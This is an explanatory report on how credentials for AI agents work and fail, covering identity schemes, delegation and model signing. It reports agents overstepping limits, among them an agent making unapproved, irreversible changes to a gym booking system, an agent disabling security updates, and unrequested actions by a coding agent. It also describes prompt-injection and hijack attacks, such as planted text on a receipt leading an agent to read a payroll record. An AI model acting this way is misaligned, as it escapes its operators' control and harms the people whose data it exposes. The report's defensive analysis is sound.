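# How credentials for AI agents can turn into privileged attack positions

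## What an AI agent's credential proves

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and connected programs carry them out. The operator states a goal, such as settling this month's travel claims, and the model decides which mailbox to read, which database to query and when to send a payment. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) treats action as the difference between agents and chatbots, since an agent acts on decisions that the model makes while it is running.

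Most of the tools an agent uses belong to other systems, which need a reason to accept its requests. An agent credential is data the agent presents to show them who it is or what it may do, such as a token, a key or a certificate. The issuer creates the credential and vouches for it, and the relying party checks it and decides whether to act on it. Once an agent passes the check, other systems give it access, and the people who watch those systems have little reason to suspect it. Credentials exist to provide this trusted position, which an attacker would also want.

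### Who is calling, and on whose behalf

"Logging in" combines several things that security engineers keep separate. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a planned NIST project, treats identification, authentication, authorization and delegation as distinct problems for agents.

Identification means giving an agent a name that no other agent in the same setting shares. Authentication means proving that name, which the caller does by showing that it controls a secret tied to it. Authorization is the decision to let the caller do a particular thing, and a credential's scope is the set of actions it permits. Delegation passes some of one party's authority to another, as when a manager lets an agent file claims for her. Much of the standard US wording comes from NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity.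 The *Glossary* was written with people in mind and uses "subject" to mean a natural person, so applying its vocabulary to agents stretches it a little.

South explains that when an agent works for somebody, the software must prove that it is the program it claims to be, and the person must prove who they are and which permissions they mean to pass on. A common shortcut is to give the agent the person's own password or session. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes private equity firms whose AI assistants read deal documents under partners' credentials, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then record the agent's actions as the person's, so an investigator cannot tell from them which of the two did the damage.

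An agent also needs authorization more than once in a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has a second agent review the draft and sends the result to an outside recipient. Reading the records, having the draft reviewed and sending the result each require a separate permission. So does passing the records to a hosted processing service, because that service then sees their contents. Permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it. Zhou and Zhang use "authority" for everything a party may access or cause to happen, and "grant" for the part of it that a user gives an agent for one task under stated conditions.

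### Signatures, certificates and chains of trust

Many agent credentials use public-key cryptography. Software generates two mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a file or message, the owner's software runs a calculation on the data with the private key and attaches the result, called the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the data. If even one character of the data changes, the check fails. Unless the cryptography is broken, only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes.

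A successful signature check shows that the data are unchanged and that someone with the private key signed them, but not that the data are true. NIST also notes that a signature does not hide the data or, by itself, stop replay, in which somebody copies a signed message and sends it again.

A public key is only a long number, so a certificate is needed to show whose it is. A certificate is a signed document that ties a name to a public key. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature browsers and other software accept as evidence of which site or publisher a key belongs to. To check that signature, the relying party needs the CA's public key, which may come with a certificate from a higher CA, and so on up to a root, a key that the relying party's software already holds. The software checks every link below the root by calculation, but it trusts the root because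 the software's maker or administrator chose to put it there.

An agent's token often has a shorter chain of trust. The company's identity service signs the token with a secret signing key, and the company's other systems hold the matching public key to check the signature. Anyone who steals an issuer's signing key can make credentials in any name that issuer could vouch for.

### Three sources of trust

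*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates several layers that the word "agent" covers: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority somebody has delegated to it. Any of these can change without the others changing, and one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. Different kinds of proof apply to different layers.

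An identity credential shows who is calling. A model signature shows that the model's files are the ones a named party signed and have not changed since. Remote attestation, a signed statement from a computer's hardware, shows which software is running on which hardware.

A credential may not even prove who is calling. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, says that bearer tokens and static keys do not prove identity. A proof-of-possession token comes closer because it works only with a secret key held by its owner.

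None of the three proofs covers what the agent will do next or the intent behind it. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the container from its contents. They say authentication covers the token or certificate, but not the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its instructions or its intent. This is slightly too strong when the other proofs are included, because a model signature covers the weights and attestation can cover the software around them.

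Proof of identity has never guaranteed honest conduct, whether from an employee with a badge or a website with a certificate, but it reveals less about agents than about conventional software. In a conventional system, as Zhou and Zhang point out, the code fixes which calls the program can make, so a relying party that knows the code knows a good deal about how the program will behave. An agent decides what to do at run time, based on text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. The same model can also give different outputs for the same input, so knowing exactly which files and software are running reveals much less about what the agent will do.

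### Four ways a valid credential serves the wrong end

In the most familiar kind of attack, someone steals a copy of the agent's credential and uses it from elsewhere, while the agent may still be working perfectly. According to NIST, organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, adds that attackers can steal keys when organisations never change them or share one key among several agents.

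In a hijack, an outsider controls the agent's software, session or instructions without taking its credential. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent with wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. These actions happen under the agent's name, so the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour deliberately planted in a model, is also a hijack because it gives an outsider control of part of the agent's software.

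An agent can also go wrong by acting on false or planted content in a web page, an invoice or a tool description while still working on its operator's task. When that content is planted instructions, engineers call it indirect prompt injection. The agent breaks the rule, stated by Zhou and Zhang, that information can influence a decision without granting authority. A staff directory may supply the right address for a report, but that doesn't authorize the agent to send it. The boundary between a misled agent and a hijacked one is blurred. If planted text keeps steering the agent for the rest of the session, an outsider in effect controls its instructions, and Otsuka and colleagues count that as a hijack.

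A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its operator did not intend, can cause harm without an outsider. NIST lists this risk separately from hostile data and backdoors, noting that models nobody has compromised may still exploit loopholes in their goals or pursue the wrong ones. In an example from the joint guidance, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. A notice of 11 August from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays a real case that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo that.

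The stakes in the gym case were small. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, describes a more serious version, which it calls a "synthetic insider threat". In this version, an agent with properly granted access gathers data, credentials and influence through steps that its permissions allow and that break no rules. The gym case is evidence that an agent may take a shortcut, but it is hardly evidence that one would carry out such a long campaign.

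The route determines what would help. Replacing a stolen token locks out the thief, but a misaligned agent that receives a new token has the same access as before.

### An expenses agent asks for a payroll record

Suppose a company runs an expenses agent, and Maria in the finance team tells it to refund a colleague's train fare. The agent needs the colleague's bank details, which are in his payroll record, so it sends a request to the payroll service. The company is careful, so it uses proof-of-possession tokens, model files signed by the model's supplier, and hardware that can attest to the agent's software. The payroll service runs its checks.

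1. Did the company's identity service sign this token? The payroll service tests the signature with the public key it holds. It passes.
2. Is the token still good? It has not expired, it names the payroll service as its recipient, and it is not on the list of revocations (credentials that the issuer has withdrawn early).
3. Does the caller hold the secret key that belongs to the token? The caller has signed the request with that key, so yes.
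4. For whom is the agent acting? The token names Maria, and Maria may read payroll records.
5. Does the scope cover the request? The scope is "read payroll records", and the agent is asking to read one.
6. Are the model files the ones the supplier signed, and does the hardware report the approved software? Yes to both.

The service returns the record and writes a line in its log: expenses agent, for Maria, one record read.

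Now suppose a dishonest claimant has typed into a receipt that company policy requires the managing director's payroll record in every claim file. The agent treats this as a rule and requests the record. It presents the same token, with the same valid signature, expiry date and recipient, and signs the new request correctly with the secret key it still holds. Maria's rights have not changed, and the token's scope, "read payroll records", covers the director's record. The model files and software are also unchanged, so the model signature and the attestation give the same results as before. The service returns the record, and the new log line differs from the old one only in the employee's number.

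Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them.

If the token had covered only the claimant's record, this request would have failed the scope check. That is a strong argument for narrow scopes, but an agent often discovers what it needs halfway through a task, and Zhou and Zhang accept that the initial grant has to leave room for this. A misled agent can also do harm by sending a record it is allowed to read to the wrong person, unless another system checks the transfer.

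The payroll service's prospects depend on the route.

| Route | Who or what picks the request | Which check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The thief | Proof of possession, if the thief has the token but lacks the secret key |
| Hijacked agent | The outsider | Model signature or attestation, if the outsider replaced files or software; none if the outsider controls only the session or the instructions |
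| Misled agent | The agent, relying on false or planted text | None, while the request stays within scope |
| Misaligned agent | The agent, pursuing an aim its operator did not intend | None, while the request stays within scope |

### Kinds of evidence

The payroll example is a design analysis that uses what each check compares to work out what it cannot detect. Otsuka and colleagues do the same on a larger scale, drawing on a review of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports. Such analysis can show that a gap exists, but not how often it causes problems in practice. The designs are also still changing. In November 2026, NCCoE was still inviting comments through *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page for the NIST project that Booth and colleagues proposed ("SI" is short for Super Intelligence, the page's term for AI).

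In laboratory studies, researchers give a model valid access in a controlled setting and record what it does. A single clear result proves that a behaviour can occur, and repeated trials show which conditions lead to it. The rates found in these trials are harder to apply to an office or a bank, where the tasks differ. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

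Surveys record what organisations believe about their own agents and credentials, so they are useful for learning about common practice but weak on anything the respondents have failed to notice. Public consultations are even weaker evidence of events. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents present novel security threats, but this is the informed opinion of people who chose to answer NIST's notice.

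One good incident report can show that an attack is possible in practice, because it describes a case with real access and real defenders. But counting reports doesn't give the rate of such attacks, because unnoticed attacks go unreported. An agent that stays within the scope of a valid credential leaves few signs of an attack.

The longest record of credential failures predates AI agents. Certificate authorities have vouched for websites since the 1990s, and intruders have broken into some of these authorities and issued false certificates. This history shows how issuers fail, how long a failure can go unnoticed, and how disruptive it is to withdraw trust from an issuer that everyone's software relies on. It is directly relevant to stolen keys and careless issuers, but of little help in understanding a misaligned agent whose credential nobody stole and whose issuer made no mistake.

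## How agent identity schemes work and where their designs leave gaps

The payroll service in the expenses example checked identity using one token from one issuer. Companies that run agents usually combine several schemes because different groups of engineers built them for different purposes: to prove which program is calling, to pass on a user's permission, or to let one company's agent find another's. Five designs are the most common, and what an attacker gains from a valid credential depends a good deal on the design.

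### Certificates for running programs

A newly started program needs a secret to prove its identity, but the system that issues secrets must first know the program's identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that addresses this problem, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. SPIRE identifies a program by inspecting it instead of asking it for a password.

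According to Otsuka and colleagues, each identity registered in SPIRE lists properties that its holder must have, such as a specific user account on the machine and a specific fingerprint of the software image. SPIRE runs a helper program on every machine. When a process requests a credential, the helper looks up those properties for itself, and SPIRE issues the credential only if they match the registered ones. A rogue process therefore can't obtain the identity of another process on the same machine just by requesting it. The credential is a short-lived certificate or signed token. Two programs that hold such certificates can open an encrypted connection and verify each other's identities without having shared a password.

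This is the most mature part of agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues graded ten standards, regulations and guidance documents, and SPIFFE, which they grouped with a related standards effort, was the only entry they judged ready for production. The payments company Block already uses it alongside OAuth, the permission standard described below. But a SPIFFE certificate contains a name and no permissions, so the relying party has to keep its own rules about what each name may do. The name also identifies only a process, so SPIRE can correctly confirm an expenses agent's software image while the agent is following instructions planted in a receipt.

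An encrypted connection proves who is at the other end, but an agent's request often passes through a coordinating agent and a tool gateway before it reaches the data, so services further along can't identify the original caller. AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would add a signature to each request. The agent uses a private key to sign the request's address, the time and a number used only once, which produces a proof-of-possession token that later services can check.

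### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an app access to a service, such as a calendar, without giving the app their password. When the user approves the request on a consent screen, an authorization server (the issuer) gives the app a token that lists what the app may do. The calendar service (the relying party) then checks the token.

OAuth assumes a person at the screen and an app that calls one service. But agents keep working long after the person has left, and they call services in chains. Otsuka and colleagues say that developers who use unmodified OAuth for agents end up either letting the agent replay the user's own token or giving it a static key with broad access.

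An on-behalf-of exchange avoids both. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to the authorization server, and receives a new token that lists the user and the agent in separate fields. In the expenses example, the "sub" (subject) field would hold Maria's name and the "act" (actor) field would hold the agent's. The payroll service can then log both identities and apply rules that depend on both, for instance that Maria may change bank details herself but no agent may change them for her.

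According to South, OAuth works well inside one organisation when the user and agent are working at the same time. It may fall short when the agent works alone, crosses into another company's systems or serves several people at once. For example, an agent in a team's chat channel answers members with different permissions in one conversation, and South found no popular protocol that supports this.

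### Cards that operators publish about their agents

Companies also want their agents to find and use agents they have never dealt with. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) supports this through Agent Cards, which operators publish at a standard web address. Each card is a small file that lists an agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how callers must authenticate. If the operator signs the card, callers can check which key signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

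The issuer here vouches for itself. Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party confirms where the model came from or how it behaves, so a dishonest operator can publish whatever it likes. The card grants no access, because A2A leaves authorization to other protocols, but it can attract work and, with it, other people's data. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) lists vetting, governance and discovery as needs of an open agent network, and a signed card helps only with discovery.

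### One login for many tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. An MCP server might offer one tool for searching customer records and another for sending email, and the agent's model picks between them. The protocol began without authentication. South reports that by October 2025 its community had settled on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth. South recommends that a separate authorization server make the access decisions, so that a company can apply its existing login rules.

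After checking the agent's token, the MCP server must log in to the system behind the tool, such as a sales database. MCP had not fully standardized this second login, so developers often wrote their own. It also let any program register itself as a client and collect credentials, which show little more than that somebody registered. South calls this open registration a critical flaw because it fills servers with anonymous clients.

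Otsuka and colleagues list further weaknesses. Once an agent has logged in to a server, it can reach every tool there without a separate check for each one, and an intruder who takes over the server gets the combined permissions of all its tools. A tool call also doesn't refer to the consent that justified it, so an investigator can't tell from the call whether Maria's instruction or a line on a receipt triggered it. A careful developer can add a check for each tool, but Zhou and Zhang note that the protocol itself standardizes only coarse scopes.

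### Brokers that keep the credential

A broker, also called a token vault, holds the credential and gives the agent only a handle, a reference that is useless without the broker. To call a service, the agent presents the handle, and the broker either makes the call itself or gives the agent a short-lived token for that one call. Otsuka and colleagues say that a thief who copies data out of the agent gets nothing usable. This is true only when the broker makes the call, because otherwise the agent briefly holds a real token.

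Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter research design, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of one operation and the credential's custodian carries out only an operation that matches. All brokers gather many secrets in one place, so an intruder who breaks into a broker may gain far more than by compromising any single agent.

The table separates a thief who copies the credential from an outsider who steers the agent and leaves the credential where it is.

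| Scheme | Issuer | Relying party | What a thief gains | What someone steering the agent gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate | The organisation's SPIRE service | The program at the other end of the connection | The process's name until the certificate expires, if the thief also has the private key | Whatever other services allow that process |
| OAuth token | An authorization server | The service that holds the data | The token's full scope until it expires, if it is a bearer token | The same scope, and perhaps fresh tokens |
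| Signed Agent Card | The agent's operator | The caller's software | Nothing, since the card is public | The work and data that callers send |
| MCP login | An authorization server | The MCP server | The server's tools, within the token's scope, if it is a bearer token | The same tools |
| Broker handle | The broker | The broker | Little, if the broker also checks who presents the handle | Any call the broker would make for the agent |

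Proof of possession and credential brokers give substantial protection against credential theft, but much less against an attacker who manipulates an agent into misusing its access, because the request still comes from the legitimate agent.

### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the underlying problem with an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also let customers name a file for debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler wrote its output over the bills.

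The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy argued that the compiler was acting for two parties and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each file. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and carry permission to use it. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which he didn't have.

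A language-model agent is easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler. The compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names, but a model takes in the user's instruction, a web page and a tool's reply as the same kind of text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and named this mixing of inputs as one of four root causes behind the problems they address. Capabilities would help with agents too, provided that each agent receives only the ones its task needs. An agent that starts work with all of Maria's permissions has the same weakness as the compiler.

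### Authority that should shrink

Agents also pass work to each other. Maria's expenses agent might send foreign receipts to a translation agent, which might then call a currency agent. Under a rule called scope attenuation, each handover may narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it, so no agent in the chain may do more than Maria originally allowed. The currency agent needs very few permissions, so an attacker who takes it over should gain little.

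Cryptographers know how to build tokens that satisfy this rule. Zhou and Zhang mention a research system, CAPMAS, that uses macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new signature from the restriction and the previous signature, then passes on the token with only the new signature. The next party can add more restrictions but cannot recover the signature of the less restricted token.

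Getting services to agree is harder. Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of delegation, and no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If one company's token permits "mail.send" and the next company's permits "outbound messages", software has no general way to decide whether the second is narrower. The receiving company may also have no prior reason to trust the issuer. OAuth works for one handover, but by the third or fourth, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorized which agent to take which action. A better format may not help long chains much if it is adopted piecemeal. Rashidi reports a formal result from one of the surveyed papers that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it.

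A delegation chain can also narrow permissions correctly at every step and still exceed what the user allowed. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. The same thing can happen when an agent retries an order that timed out but had gone through. The usual remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it, leaving nothing for the other agent to reserve. For retries, the service needs an order number that stays the same across attempts. This is harder with agents because, after a timeout, an agent may split the order or switch tools, and the new attempt no longer carries the old number.

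Limits can disappear in translation, too. Suppose the user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the company's policy system records exactly that. The system then issues a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service can validate this credential perfectly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the system has broken as a formula. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, E(M(P)) everything those controls allow to happen, and α a translation of those effects into the policy's own terms. The system preserves the user's limits if

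α(E(M(P))) ⊆ Allowed(P),

where Allowed(P) is the set of outcomes the policy permits. Delivery to Bob belongs to the left-hand set and not to the right. Software can test the condition only if somebody has described accurately what each tool can do, including where it sends data.

### When every check passes

Otsuka and colleagues coined the term "agent identity integrity gap" for what an agent credential can't prove even when its cryptography works. A credential can show which model is running and that a trusted operator issued the credential, but not that the agent is carrying out the intent of its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) or that only one copy of the agent is using that identity.

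They describe three ways to exploit the gap. In the first, which they call puppeteering, planted text takes control of an agent mid-session, and every check still passes, as in the payroll example. In the second, an operator runs hundreds of copies of an agent under one credential, which would distort any vote or reputation score that counts agents. In the third, an agent in a delegation chain presents a copy of another agent's credential, which the receiver can't tell from the original unless the credential is tied to a particular machine.

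Copying and impersonation are mostly problems of key handling. Keeping keys on a single machine makes both harder, although Otsuka and colleagues say that even hardware protection doesn't prove that an agent is unique. Protecting keys doesn't prevent puppeteering, because the attacker doesn't need the key, and it doesn't prevent misalignment either. Otsuka and colleagues consider "behavioral contracts", formal rules that software enforces while the agent runs, and conclude that an agent could satisfy every rule while pursuing the wrong objective.

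Rashidi's survey reaches much the same conclusion from work on coding agents. Access controls encode whether an action is permitted, but not whether a particular use of it matches what the user wanted. Rashidi cites a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which the coding agent Claude Code took unrequested actions at a rate of 0.0% when the prompt stated what was authorized, and 17.1% when researchers removed that statement. Its permissions covered all of those actions.

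Better design can narrow the gap, at least for misled agents. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, a research system that separates planning from the processing of outside data. It tracks where each value came from and checks a policy at every tool call. In the payroll example, such a system could refuse to look up an employee whose name came from a receipt. It depends on correct labels and a sensible policy, and it would do little about an agent whose own plan was the problem. Otsuka and colleagues claim that more engineering alone will not close the gaps. For misled agents, that looks too pessimistic, since CaMeL goes beyond authentication.

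### The case for giving agents identities

An agent without its own identity usually gets access by using a person's. This is the strongest argument for agent identity, and it means the risks above should be compared with the risks of agents using people's identities.

An agent that works under Maria's password blurs the log. It can also do everything she can do, and the company can't lock it out without locking her out too. If the agent has its own identity and an on-behalf-of token, the log names both of them, the agent's scope can be smaller than Maria's, and an administrator can withdraw its access without affecting hers. South wants this kind of delegation to replace impersonation, with the agent proving what authority it has received while remaining distinguishable from the user. NIST likewise calls for agents to be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and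 permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues suggests that only 21.9% of organisations do this.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, down to a single chat session, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. They compared these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular Boeing 747 and lead to information about it and others of its type. Without identifiers, investigators may not know who to look into after an incident, and someone facing a malfunctioning system may not know who to ask to shut it down. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most warranted for systems that could have a large effect, such as those that make payments or contact people.

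*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes adding agent-specific credentials to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, the login standard built on it. The proposal also translates permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. As Rashidi notes, an organisation could adopt it without replacing its existing login systems.

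Most of the attack position comes from the agent's access. Giving the agent a credential separate from the user's can make that position smaller and easier to see, but only if the company grants the agent less access than the user has and relying parties don't start treating "verified agent" as "safe agent".

Strict identity requirements create problems of their own. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when a company blocks agents without official credentials, some employees will move their useful but unregistered agents to places where nobody logs them. Small developers may fail the requirement because they lack an identity team, even if their agents are trustworthy. The case for strict requirements is also weaker outside the workplace. NIST points out that a business has little control over the identity of its customers' agents, and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if the customer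 has shared a password. South adds that agents that operate a browser's visual interface bypass the authorization controls built for programs.

### How far narrow scopes and brokers help

Narrow scopes limit the damage however an agent goes wrong, and the laboratory evidence for strict limits is encouraging. The Open Agent Passport, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, checks each tool call against a fixed policy before the call runs. In reported tests, a strict policy cut attackers' success from 74.6% to 0%, on the assumption that nobody had compromised the enforcement software. Rashidi found that papers proposing such controls tested them against attacks the researchers had designed themselves. All of the papers assumed that the person writing the policy was honest, and none addressed mistakes in the policy.

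Writing the policy is the difficult part. Booth and colleagues ask in their concept paper how to establish least privilege, the minimum access a job requires, when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. South says that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege. One option is to ask a person for approval whenever the agent needs more access. South expects users to face thousands of such requests, and NIST compares the likely result to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired employee approves one.

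Zhou and Zhang's more promising idea is to consider permissions when choosing a plan. Let needs(π) be the permissions that plan π requires and G the permissions the user has already granted. Among the plans that would achieve the goal well enough, the agent should look for one with needs(π) ⊆ G, and ask for more permissions only if it finds none. For example, a report-writing agent could process records on the company's own machine instead of sending them to an outside service, if either would give a good enough result. If the analysis considered only the plan that uses the outside service, disclosing the records would count as "necessary". The method relies on the agent, or other software, to compare plans honestly and competently, so it helps more with a well-behaved agent than with a misaligned one.

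Scopes also cover only the credentials that the company meant the agent to have, so narrowing them does not restrict another token that somebody left in a configuration file. NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or using a forgotten credential it comes across.

Brokers help with that by leaving fewer credentials exposed, and they largely prevent theft from the agent itself. An ordinary broker wouldn't have protected the managing director's payroll record, because the misled agent would have presented its handle and the broker would have made the call. A broker like SUDP would have stopped the request if Maria had approved only a lookup of the claimant's record, but not if the agent had asked her to approve a lookup of the director's and she had clicked yes. Together, narrow scopes and brokers reduce the objection to what an agent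 can do within its scope. That may be trivial for an agent that reads one calendar, but it can be most of the risk for one that pays suppliers.

### Standards at the end of 2026

NIST took comments on the concept paper until April 2026. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. The notice still described the demonstration project as planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and on 27 October it followed its August post on agent identity with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The demonstration project will produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. As Booth and colleagues proposed it, the initial effort covers agents inside enterprises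 and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, where trust between issuers and relying parties is hardest to establish.

Standards groups have started to address several of these gaps. NIST's August post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which let an OAuth request specify a detailed permission instead of a broad scope, and Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry an authorization's context along a chain of calls so that authority shrinks as agents pass it on. AIMS, the most comprehensive of the drafts that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed, was an individual submission as of April, and its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

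Industry groups have been writing guidance. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. That month, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agent systems require fine-grained responses from an identity layer that is still maturing.

By November, when Zhou and Zhang published their survey, researchers had built many mechanisms that tie authority to a specific operation, while MCP and A2A still offered coarse scopes. Zhou and Zhang also ask evaluators to examine both what an agent did and what unauthorized effects remained possible, because an agent that behaves well in a trial may hold a credential that would have let it do a great deal of harm.

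## Signed model weights and tests for hidden behaviour

The schemes in the previous section identify a running program but reveal little about the model inside it, which largely determines what the agent does. Companies often download that model from a model hub such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. A model signature lets companies check that the files they run are the ones the publisher released.

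### How a model signature works

A model usually comes as several files, which hold its weights, its settings and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process). With a separate signature for each file, users would have many signatures to collect and check, and the set could drift out of step. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) covers all the files with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works like this:

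1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model files themselves stay as they were.
4. The user's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again from the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. One mismatch is enough to fail the check.

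*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. Users should check the files after downloading them and ideally again just before loading them into memory.

The publisher also needs a signing key, and a key that stays in use for years may leak. Sigstore, an open framework for signing software, avoids this with certificates that last only long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or training system proves its identity through an existing login, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for that identity. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. A company that watches the log can also spot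 an insider releasing a model in its name.

Anyone with a suitable login can get a certificate, so a valid signature means little until the user's software also checks whose it is.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One example is a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it ties the files to NVIDIA as publisher and not directly to Meta. IBM signs Granite models and tells users which IBM identity to look for. Google has tried a different arrangement in a prototype for its hub, Kaggle, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This is easy for developers, but the signature covers whatever arrives at the hub, including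 any change somebody made beforehand.

Signing seems rare elsewhere. Model signatures are "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face, according to the page for *modelvet*, a tool for vetting downloaded models, though this is one developer's impression and not a measurement.

There is less evidence about who checks the signatures. NGC shows a "Signed" badge, and the Kaggle prototype verifies signatures and displays the result, so a user can rely on the hub or run the check independently. Badges don't help when software downloads a model automatically. *modelvet*'s developer points out that Hugging Face's standard download functions don't let a script check whether a file passed the site's malware scan.

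AI agents don't seem to make up for this. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six models on installing research software. None of the test groups ran a verification command, even with the most expensive hosted model, which cost 70 times as much as the cheapest. The test involved software packages, not model weights, but an agent that doesn't verify packages is unlikely to verify weights unless its developers build the check into the surrounding software.

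Even a careful user may run files that the publisher's signature doesn't cover. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. The conversion changes the files, and a third party usually does it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for quantized copies. None of the 198 that qualified recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and compare the results.

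Better records could close much of this gap. Liu and Tsai supplied settings that the publishers of four repositories had left out, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors. Having the converter sign its own copy would be simpler, but a dishonest converter could produce a valid signature for a tampered copy. If the original weights were malicious, an honest conversion would preserve the malicious behaviour and still pass the comparison.

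### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May a copycat repository named "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" was first on Hugging Face's trending list. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including its link to OpenAI's real documentation. They also added instructions to run a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

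The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count is therefore not a reliable count of victims. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, uploaded on 24 April and named after models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, with a nearly identical malicious file.

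The stolen data included saved passwords, browser sessions, OAuth tokens and remote login keys. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it. A developer who builds agents may keep the agents' credentials on the same machine, in which case a fake model could give an attacker the agents' privileged access.

Signing is a good defence against this kind of attack. The attackers could not have reused a signature from OpenAI, because the script they added would not have matched the manifest. But they could have validly signed the whole package under their own account. A signature check would therefore have stopped the attack only if OpenAI had signed the real model, the user's software had required OpenAI's signature, and the check had happened before the user ran the script.

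### Hidden behaviour in unchanged files

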